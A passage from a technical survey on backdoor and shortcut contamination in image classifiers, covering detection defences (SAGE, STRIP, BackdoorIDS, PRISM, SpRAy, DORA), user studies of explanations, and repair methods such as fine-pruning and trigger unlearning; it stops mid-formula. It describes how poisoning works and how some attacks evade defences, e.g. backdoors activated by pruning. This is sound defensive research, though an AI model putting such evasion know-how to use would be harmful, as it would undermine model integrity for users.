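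If contaminated images are rare, setting aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss would catch mostly easy clean ones. When the rare images have true labels, the pattern has little error to correct, as in the linear model described earlier, so their loss falls about as fast as that of the other images in the class. When they have false labels, their loss may even stay high until the network memorises them, as with ordinary labelling mistakes. In a set of 50,000 images with 25 contaminated ones, at least 475 of the 500 set aside would be clean.

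Other training signals are also poor at identifying poisoned images that have true labels. Han and colleagues tested EPIC, which compares the changes that individual images would make to the weights and drops isolated images during training. The attacks used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images with true labels to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. When the network learned from scratch, EPIC removed about 40% of the training set but fewer than 60 of the poisoned images on average, while removing 40% at random would have removed about 200. Even so, the attacks succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials, compared with 75% to 100% without a defence, so a drop in attack success is poor evidence that a filter has found the contaminated images.

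*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* instead checks whether training on one group of images improves accuracy on another. It assumes that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones. In the eight tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, networks trained after this filtering correctly classified 82% to 86% of triggered images in seven cases and 71% in the eighth, an attack in which the poisoned images kept their true labels. Such attacks can violate the assumption, because a picture of a dog with the trigger added still helps the network learn about dogs.

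### Starting from two confirmed examples

Many defences compare suspicious images with a set of known clean images, usually 100 to several thousand. Han and colleagues cite a test in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance. Their own method, SAGE, also uses images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, it needs 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

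SAGE doesn't use the suspect network's representation. It trains a separate network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, then compares each training image with the 22 examples:

score = Σⱼ gⱼ·exp(τ·cⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the cosine between the representations of the image and example j, and gⱼ is 1 if the example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. τ determines how strongly the closest examples count. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples scores 2/22, or about 0.09. To reach 0.5, the two poisoned examples must have, on average, ten times the average weight of a clean one.

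Against the attacks on single pictures, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. Networks trained from scratch lost about 5 points of accuracy, but removing images probably wasn't the cause, because a defence that removed only about 0.4% of the training set showed the same loss.

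Backdoors were harder to remove. Each attack in the next table poisoned 1% of the training images, which kept their true labels. Narcissus computes its trigger by optimisation, while the three Wicked attacks choose which images to mark. Confusion Training mixes randomly mislabelled clean images into the training data. This makes ordinary images hard to fit, but the network can still fit poisoned images by using the trigger, which exposes them.

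| Attack | Success without defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 34% |

Depending on the attack, activation clustering ranges from the best result in the table to no effect, so its success against one attack doesn't predict its success against another. SAGE is more consistent but leaves a working backdoor in many cases. It also needs somebody to find two poisoned images first, which is easy for a visible watermark but difficult for changes that professional annotators miss. When the researchers drew SAGE's clean examples at random instead of evenly from the classes, it removed several times as many clean images.

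### Checking incoming images

A user without the training images can still test each new image before accepting the network's answer. STRIP, a 2019 method, blends the image with several others and has the network classify each blend. The predictions for a clean image usually vary because the other images also affect the result. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network can predict the target class for every blend.

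STRIP measures this variation by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p·log₂ p. With ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.1 bits if one has a probability of 99%. An unusually low average over the blends suggests a trigger. But blending can disable a faint trigger, or hide the object needed by a trigger that works only on one source class, and the predictions then vary as they would for a clean image.

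*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks the image instead of blending it. The method is designed for pretrained networks that turn images into representations for other models. It divides an image into 256 patches and hides them one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are hidden. For a clean image, the representation should change gradually. A trigger dominates the representation at first, so hiding other parts of the image has little effect. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the representation shifts abruptly towards the image's actual content.

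The test checks for this jump by clustering the sequence of representations. It sets the radius for grouping neighbouring points to a multiple of the average distance between the first five representations, so the radius is small for a triggered image, whose early representations are almost identical. An image that produces more than one cluster counts as triggered. A trigger that fits inside one patch would stay visible for the whole sequence in a quarter of runs, and the test would probably miss it.

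The next table compares BackdoorIDS with two other tests. PatchProcessing, a relative of STRIP, drops or shuffles patches and checks whether the label changes. DeDe reconstructs the image from its representation and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. Each cell gives the share of triggered images detected, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
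|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96% / 17% | 84% / 23% | 89% / 19% |
| Drupe | 83% / 19% | 75% / 25% | 70% / 21% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional network | 93% / 28% | 63% / 32% | 70% / 25% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 96% / 26% | 83% / 27% | 55% / 28% |
| BadVision | 97% / 24% | 41% / 28% | 7% / 30% |

BackdoorIDS detected the most triggered images in every case, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Even against BadEncoder, where it had the fewest false alarms, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of images had a trigger, as in these tests, and about 0.5% if one image in a thousand did. Counting every flagged image as a failure lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 to 19 percentage points in the four classification tests. Huang and colleagues report that using more of the early representations to set the radius brought false alarms close to zero but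 reduced detection somewhat, so the default settings may not be the best choice.

In the Drupe test, only 49% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught. The detection rate therefore understates how well BackdoorIDS protects the model. Abbasi and colleagues point out that attackers can evade such tests with triggers that adapt to each image or survive the alterations the tests make.

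### A second model as auditor

An independent model can also check the classifier's answers. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* introduces PRISM, which does this with a vision-language model such as CLIP. If a red square makes the suspect classifier label a picture of a frog as an aeroplane, a model that never learned the trigger should give that label little support.

The auditor gives each class a score based on how closely the image matches the class's name and the average of images already accepted for that class. PRISM then compares the classifier's answer ŷ with the best alternative:

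Δ = exp(S_ŷ − max over i ≠ ŷ of S_i)

A value below 1 means that the auditor prefers another class. General models are often wrong about specialised images, so PRISM doesn't reject every such answer. For each class, it tracks the mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness γ of Δ over accepted images, and sets the threshold at

μ + (−2 + γ/2)·σ

With a mean of 1.05, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a skewness of 0.4, the threshold is 0.96. If Δ is lower, PRISM uses the auditor's answer instead.

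Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM detected an average of 99.5% of the triggered images that fooled the classifier and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. On German traffic signs, the figures were 96.3% and 6.8%, even though CLIP alone could identify only 25% of the signs. The auditor thus doesn't need to identify an image correctly, as long as it gives the target class unusually little support.

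When the auditor had a backdoor with the same trigger and target, the attack succeeded on every image despite PRISM. A backdoor in the auditor with a different trigger or a different target had almost no effect on the defence. Writing "Plane" in red in the corner of each picture also weakened PRISM, because CLIP reads text. The word alone made CLIP classify 60% of images from other classes as aeroplanes, and the attack success rate under PRISM rose to 15.6%.

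### A trigger or a natural feature

All of these methods assume something about what distinguishes contaminated images, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. A classical statistical test for outliers can assume that clean data follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Without one, a rare hat in pictures of cats could be a planted trigger or a natural feature of the dataset. The natural backdoors described earlier, such as those in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, support this argument.

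Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of existing defences to the assumptions they rely on. Clustering, for example, fails if an attacker keeps poisoned and clean images close together in the representation. Some methods guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned images by ignoring any feature that appears in few images. But many useful features are equally rare, so these methods lose accuracy if they protect against more than a few poisoned images.

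Their replacement is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average margin of the correct label on images with that feature when exactly k training images have it. For a poisoned image, the "correct" label here is the one the attacker assigned. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

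The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images. A working backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large for some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear model that predicts a network's output for each image based on which images the network was trained on. The model's weights estimate how much each training image supports each of the others. Images with the same trigger should support one another strongly, so the method searches for a group with unusually large mutual weights. An exact search is impractical, so the method starts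 from random groups and swaps images as long as this increases the total mutual weight. It flags images that often end up in the final groups as suspicious.

The researchers first checked the assumption using the known poisoned images. In seven of the eight attacks, estimated trigger strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97. The AUC was 0.61 for the remaining attack, which used so many poisoned images that half of them already produced the full effect. Adding one more changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 0.99. The argument that strength must be large for some k is therefore sound, but the user has to find the right k.

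The check doesn't compare the trigger with every natural feature, so the blind search provides better evidence. Its scores had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. After the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of images, or 20% in one case, new networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered images in all eight tests. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 points. Incompatibility clustering, which doesn't involve training 100,000 networks, did slightly better in six of the tests, but the new method was more reliable against the two attacks that added a trigger to correctly labelled images without distorting them.

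The method removes images even if nobody has poisoned the data. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each additional picture. Such pictures could be among the first the method removes.

The watermark on ImageNet's carton images could have the opposite problem. If many training images already carry it, one more has little effect, and the watermark's measured strength may be low. More fundamentally, if such watermarks are common in carton pictures on the web, they help predict the label there. A test that uses only web images and their labels then gives no basis for calling the model's reliance on them a mistake.

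An auditor trained on web images may have learned the same association. PRISM's standard CLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, and LAION contains watermarked cartons. The association seems weak, because in the ImageNet-W tests the watermark helped CLIP models recognise cartons but hardly raised their average carton probability over all images. The auditor would therefore probably still reject "carton" for a watermarked dog, but might accept that label for a watermarked suitcase.

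Whether the watermark is a contaminant depends on what the classifier is for. A program that sorts online product listings could reasonably use a carton factory's name as evidence that an image shows a carton. Images from a warehouse camera will show cartons without the watermark, so relying on it there is a shortcut.

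## Finding unwanted patterns with explanations of predictions

People must notice a pattern before they can judge whether a classifier should rely on it. Explanation methods can help by showing which pixels or learned features contributed to a prediction. A person can then look for any that are irrelevant to the task, such as a line of text in the corner of a horse photograph.

### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

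A heatmap assigns a number to each pixel and displays the numbers as colours. Many heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much a class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

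The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron j has a share Rⱼ of the score and passes it to the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ)·Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. If a neuron with a share of 4 received contributions of 6 and 2 from two neurons, those neurons get shares of 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become very large. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 would turn a share of 1 into shares of 50 and −49. Practical versions therefore treat positive and negative contributions separately.

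Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs: a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and an older type that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image regions. The two ranked horse pictures above others almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the photographer's tag.

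The researchers confirmed this by editing images. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse in a picture after they removed the tag, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

They also divided the average positive share of pixels outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. A high ratio suggests that a classifier relies on the background, without anyone having to look at a heatmap. The Fisher-vector classifier had a high ratio for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water. This measure requires hand-drawn boxes and would miss a watermark printed across the object, as in ImageNet's carton images.

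### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. The method computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers and links it to the most similar ones. If the classifier relies on a tag in the same corner of many images, the heatmaps of those images should form a group.

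The links form a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A diagonal table D contains the number of links of each heatmap. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, six heatmaps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. In real data a few links usually connect the groups, so the user looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (The researchers used a rescaled version of L, which works in the same way.)

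SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures: horses with riders, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves or the deep network's heatmaps did not produce these groups.

The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so their result for aeroplanes is better evidence that SpRAy can find an unknown contaminant. They had inspected the deep network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes, but SpRAy showed distinct groups. In one of them, the network relied on the edges of the image. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced a strip of plain blue. Changing this padding strongly affected the network's output, so the researchers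 had introduced the contaminant themselves when they prepared the images.

With SpRAy, a person must still look at the groups of heatmaps and decide which ones reflect a mistake. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that the original study also relied on people to identify the group structure from the eigenvalues. The paper's larger-scale version of SpRAy displays the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, which makes groups easier to see, but a person still has to inspect them.

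SpRAy works well when the contaminant is obvious and common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) coloured half of the images of the digit 0 red and left all other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear groups, one classified by colour and the other by shape.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out in *DORA* that SpRAy may miss artefacts without a consistent shape and position. The horse tag formed two groups simply because some pictures were upright and others wide, so a watermark placed at random might not form a group at all.

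### Directions that correspond to a pattern

Searching the network's representation instead of the pixels can reduce this dependence on position. A pattern may correspond to a direction in the representation space. Researchers can find this direction by taking the average difference between the representations of images with and without the pattern, as in the vision transformers described earlier, or by training a linear classifier to separate them.

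To measure the direction's influence on a class, the researcher shifts the representations along it and checks whether the probability of the class rises. A method called RCAV turns the results into a score from −1 to 1 and compares it with the scores of random directions. The score ignores the size of the change, so a shift that consistently raises the probability scores 1 even if the effect is tiny.

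This approach requires examples of the pattern, which someone looking for an unknown contaminant does not have. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, therefore search for directions without labelled examples. Their method trains a set of detectors on the representations of image patches. Training favours detectors that each respond to a reasonable number of patches, with only a few detectors responding to each patch. The method also shifts the patch representations to a point where every detector is on the border between responding and not responding, and favours detectors for which this shift makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. This links the detectors to features that the network uses.

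The method learns two directions for each pattern, because the best direction for detecting a pattern can differ from the change it causes in the representation. Suppose a watermark adds (1, 0) to a representation, while variation in the background adds multiples of (1, 1). A detector should project the representation onto (1, −1), which cancels the background variation but not the watermark. To imitate adding the watermark, a researcher should instead shift the representation along (1, 0).

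Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on a small network that classified pictures of chess pieces as bishops, knights or rooks. They had watermarked half the rook training images with the word "rook" in the top left corner. The network's accuracy was 93% on clean test images but 34% when every test image had the watermark, because it called every piece a rook.

The researchers then learned six directions from the training images, and one of the six detectors responded to the watermark. The area it marked had an intersection over union of 0.85 with the watermark's true location, so the overlap was 85% of the total area covered by either. The shift direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the one the researchers computed knowing which images were marked. Its influence score was 1 for "rook" and −1 for the other two classes.

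The search clearly recovered the watermark, but in favourable conditions. The overlap describes the location only roughly, because the network's last convolutional layer divides each image into only four regions. The researchers also knew what to look for. Someone who didn't would have to choose the number of directions and work out which detector was suspicious.

In larger networks, a person might have to examine hundreds of detectors. For a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, Doumanoglou and colleagues learned 512 directions and named them automatically by comparing each detector with a collection of images annotated with 1,197 concepts. The method named 407 detectors, accepting a name if the intersection over union was above 0.04. Two areas of 100 pixels each would meet this threshold with an overlap of about 8 pixels.

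On average, about 81% of the patches a detector marked contained the named concept, but the detectors found only about 20% of the patches that contained it. A watermark that isn't on the list of concepts would get the wrong name or no name. *DORA* describes a more flexible method, MILAN, which generates a short text description from the image regions that activate a neuron. A description such as "Chinese characters" would be useful, but researchers should measure how often such descriptions identify known contaminants before relying on them.

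### Features that do not fit the task

In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues look for unusual neurons or outputs, assuming that a watermark detector will behave differently from detectors of fur or wheels. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most, then measure how strongly other neurons respond to those images. They split 50,000 validation images into 100 blocks of 500 and took the most activating image from each block, because a single top image can be misleading. For example, the output for "Siberian husky" responded most to a picture of a dog sled team.

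The distance between neurons i and j is

d = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

where θ is the angle between two pairs of numbers. The first pair contains the average activations of i and j on i's images, and the second contains their average activations on j's images. If each neuron averages 4 on its own images and 0 on the other's, the pairs are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the distance is 0.71. If each averages 3 on the other's images, the pairs are (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the distance falls to 0.14.

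An outlier search over these distances finds the neurons least like the others in their layer. Bykov and colleagues report that such neurons often respond to unwanted patterns, although some respond to unusual features that the task requires. A person therefore has to look at the images that activate them to tell which is which.

A surprisingly short distance between two outputs can also reveal a contaminant. In a ResNet-18, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close together, although the objects look nothing alike. The only visible feature shared by the images that strongly activated both outputs was a watermark. In later tests for *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found that both classes were among those that responded to Chinese characters, which supports the watermark explanation.

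The search can also use artificial images, which an optimiser creates by starting from noise and adjusting it to increase a neuron's activation. This helps when the available photographs lack the pattern. For example, the artificial image for one neuron in a CLIP model shows that it responds to *Star Wars*, but the ImageNet images that activate it most do not, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures. Someone who has only a finished network and clean photographs could look for a watermark in the same way, although artificial images are usually harder to interpret than photographs.

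### Testing whether people notice an unknown cue

In all these examples, researchers skilled in explanation methods were looking for problems. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the methods help users who do not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

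A model counted as contaminated if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes changed its prediction to the target class for more than 85% of them. It counted as normal if none of the cues did this for more than 10%. The researchers tested four kinds of gradient heatmap, a concept-direction method called TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

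They compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores over the four kinds of heatmap for the hospital tag. An ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

| Task | Contaminated model and ideal heatmap, tag present | Normal model and ideal heatmap, tag present | Contaminated and normal model, tag absent |
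|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Dog breed | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.39–0.64 |

When the tag was present, the contaminated model's heatmaps highlighted it fairly well. But the normal model's heatmaps also highlighted it, almost as strongly in the dog task. A user who sees the tag highlighted could therefore reject a model that doesn't rely on it. When the tag was absent, most kinds of heatmap differed noticeably between the two models, but nothing in the image could show the user why.

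The blurred background was harder to find. Neither the heatmaps nor TCAV reliably detected it, even when the researchers tested for it directly. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes only when the user supplied them as concepts to test.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One of two groups received a warning about possible unwanted cues. The table gives the median ratings.

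| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Contaminated model, no warning | Contaminated model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who received both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the contaminated model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning, which is fair if success means rejecting the model. But even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the contaminated model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious without showing them what was wrong.

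### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity scores are a poor way to judge explanations. In their test on simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported scores close to zero for pairs of random images, so the measure evidently depends heavily on the images and how researchers prepare them.

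Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a contaminated model. For each cue, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean models, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 of each to test it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 80% | 83% | 72% |
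| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

Explanations therefore contain evidence of contamination, even for noise spread over the whole image. Some of this evidence remains when the cue is absent. From heatmaps of unmarked images, the classifier identified the model correctly 84% to 90% of the time for the target class, but only 59% to 69% of the time for other classes.

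The researchers acknowledge that people often cannot see these signs. Their classifier also doesn't solve the problem of an unknown cue, because they trained it on 70 models that had the same cue as the test models. A developer would already need to know the cue to build such a training set.

### Explanations compared with trigger inversion

Heatmaps are most useful for visible patterns that already appear in the user's images. They can reveal a pattern that contributes to a prediction without determining it, like the rarer watermarks in the horse-and-zebra experiment. Trigger inversion would probably miss such a weak shortcut.

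Trigger inversion is better suited than heatmaps to finding planted triggers when the user has only clean photographs. A heatmap cannot highlight a trigger that is absent from the image, so the user could inspect the heatmaps of all the photographs and see nothing wrong. Trigger inversion can construct a candidate pattern from the same photographs. A user who also has the training set can apply SpRAy to the images of each class, where those containing the trigger may form a group.

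Faint patterns spread over the whole image are difficult to find with either trigger inversion or heatmaps. Trigger inversion counts these patterns as large, and a heatmap spreads their influence over the object and the background, where it looks much like ordinary evidence. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2021) that also found heatmaps ineffective for cues that people cannot see.

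A visible pattern is easier to check. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag, the paired comparison described earlier can show whether the tag changes the predictions. This comparison would have shown that the dog-breed model ignored the tag.

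## Repairing a contaminated model

A developer who has the training set can remove the contaminated images and train a new network. Someone who only downloaded the network can't do this, and even for the developer a second training run may be too expensive. Either can instead repair the existing network, usually with a small set of clean images. A repair succeeds if the pattern stops affecting predictions and accuracy on clean images stays about the same.

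### Further training on clean images

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues the training on images without the pattern. It often fails because clean images give the network little reason to change its response to the pattern. Suppose a unit inside the network detects the trigger with activation a, and a weight w passes this activation on to the score of class k. With the logarithmic loss, one image changes w in proportion to

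∂L/∂w = a·(p_k − y_k)

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. On clean images a is close to zero, so w barely changes however long the training lasts. The second factor is usually small too, because the network already classifies most clean images correctly.

Weight decay shrinks w even when the gradient is zero, but very slowly. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues) used a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0001 each, with a momentum setting that makes steady changes about ten times larger. At those settings, 10,000 training steps would shrink a weight with zero gradient by about 0.1%.

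Fine-tuning poisoned CIFAR-10 networks on about 5% of the clean training data cut the success rate of a small patch from 89% to 8%, and that of a trigger that warps the image from 98% to 18%. Four other attacks still succeeded on 84% to 99.9% of images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, even the small patch still worked 89% of the time. Real networks rarely have a separate unit for the trigger, so training on clean images can disturb a backdoor by chance, which may explain the two successes. Average clean accuracy rose by about a point, so a user who checked only that number would miss the remaining backdoors.

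A backdoor can even survive retraining for a different task. The researchers who backdoored the American street-sign classifier described earlier, making it misclassify signs with a yellow square, also tested what happens when a user adapts it to Swedish signs. The user kept the network's convolutional layers and trained three new layers on clean Swedish pictures.

| Origin of the Swedish classifier | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the yellow square |
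|---|---|---|
| Clean American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger units strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger units strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

In the last two rows, the attacker had multiplied the weights leading into the units that responded only to the trigger. At a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the yellow square was about 25 points lower than for the classifier derived from a clean network. Without the multiplication, the backdoor had a smaller effect but would have been harder to notice, because that classifier did better on clean signs than the one derived from a clean network.

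Accidental shortcuts survive in the same way. New output layers trained on top of ImageNet networks can inherit a response to Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues cite their earlier work as evidence that this sensitivity persists after fine-tuning on other datasets.

### Removing a known pattern

A user who knows the pattern can paste it onto images of many classes, keep the true labels and train the model on the result. The pattern activates the unit that detects it, and any image that the pattern pushes into the wrong class produces a large error. The gradient is the product of the unit's activation and the error, so it is large too, and training weakens the connection between the unit and the wrong class.

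To reduce a ResNet-50's reliance on the ImageNet watermark, Li and colleagues overlaid watermarks at random on training images and trained only the model's output layer. Compared with training that layer on the ordinary images, this reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points and the gain in accuracy on cartons from 30 to 14 points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 points.

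The new output layer had probably also learned to cope with partly covered objects, so the smaller loss on ImageNet-W isn't all due to a weaker shortcut. The carton figures are better evidence that the shortcut weakened, although the improvement amounts to only eight of the 50 carton images. The layer still relied somewhat on the watermark, even though its training had included watermarked images of many classes.

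Another approach removes the pattern's direction from the representation. Doumanoglou and colleagues, who cite *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* as earlier work on correcting models, tried this on their chess-piece classifier, which called every watermarked piece a rook. They replaced the representation x of each image region with

x′ = ReLU(x − m·k·s)

Here s is the direction in which the watermark shifts the representation, and m is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the watermark is present. The size of the correction is k, chosen to lower the detector's reading to the average for regions without a watermark.

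To remove the watermark, the user needs to subtract the learned direction that the watermark adds, not the one the detector projects onto. In the earlier example, the watermark adds multiples of (1, 0), the background adds multiples of (1, 1), and the detector projects onto (1, −1). A background of (3, 3) with a watermark of strength 2 gives (5, 3), and the detector outputs 5 − 3 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) restores (3, 3). Subtracting 2 × (1, −1) gives (3, 5), which corrects the first coordinate but adds an error of 2 to the second.

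The experiment supported this reasoning. Subtracting the watermark's direction raised accuracy on watermarked pieces from 34% to 65%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 93% to 92%. Subtracting the detector's direction brought no improvement, and neither did subtracting nine of ten random directions, but the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. The repair was far from complete, since the classifier still misclassified 30% of watermarked bishops as rooks. Its accuracy on clean rooks also fell from 92% to 82%, but overall accuracy on clean pieces barely changed because accuracy on knights rose.

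Removing a direction from the weights worked better in the poisoned vision transformers described earlier, but the researchers had computed that direction from the actual trigger.

Bykov and colleagues used a cruder method for developers who build new classifiers on an ImageNet network. They ranked the features of DenseNet-161 by how well each separated images with Chinese characters from images without them. They left out the most sensitive features and trained a new output layer for the 256 classes of Caltech-256. Leaving out 0.5% of the 2,208 features, or about 11, greatly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to the characters, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

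This repair takes little work and needs no change to the original network. But the paper describes only one set of images with Chinese characters, so the researchers probably used the same images to choose the features and to test the result. As in their other tests, they measured only scores, not predicted labels.

### Repairing an unknown pattern

In the backdoored street-sign network, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning is designed to remove such units without requiring knowledge of the trigger. It runs clean images through the network, removes the units that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest.

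Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, tested fine-pruning against nine attacks on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning reduced the success rates of seven attacks to below 18%, but an eighth still worked on 70% of images. The ninth, DFST, builds its backdoor into the network's internal features. It still worked on all images after fine-pruning, and clean accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. If a trigger uses the same units as ordinary content, those units aren't idle on clean images, and removing them damages the classifier.

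Attackers can also design backdoors that pruning activates. Companies often make networks smaller and faster by pruning them or rounding their weights. In one network that Yang and colleagues tested, the trigger worked on 0.4% of images before pruning and on 99.99% after 50% pruning. When they applied fine-pruning first, the trigger still worked on 83%. A test of the full-size network would miss this backdoor, so users need to test the compressed version they run.

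Distillation uses a second network as a teacher. In neural attention distillation, the user prepares the teacher with a small set of clean images, then fine-tunes the contaminated network to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image the activations are strongest. In tests by Yang and colleagues, attacks' success rates after distillation ranged from 1% to 92%, depending heavily on the attack. The contaminated network is fine-tuned only on clean images, so no image directly teaches it to ignore the trigger.

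Trigger unlearning trains the network to stop associating the trigger with the attacker's label. The user first recovers a candidate trigger by trigger inversion, then pastes it onto clean images with their true labels and fine-tunes the network on them, as with a known trigger. An inaccurately recovered trigger limits the repair. Amula and colleagues tested a version of their method that used a recovered trigger. It worked well against most attacks, but when the trigger was a face mask in several designs, the attack still succeeded on 57% of images, compared with 3% for the version that did not need a recovered trigger. MCL, another method based on recovered triggers, stopped practically every attack on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 68% to 37%.

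### Pushing images away from the target class

Two newer methods need to know only the target class. Logit-margin repulsion, by Yang and colleagues, finds this class by briefly training the network to misclassify clean images. This damages ordinary features more than it damages the backdoor, so the network starts to favour the target class. The method then picks the class with the highest average log-probability, which was correct in every case the researchers report.

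The first stage of the repair then trains on clean images, with a penalty for each image that doesn't belong to the suspected class c:

penalty = max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + m)

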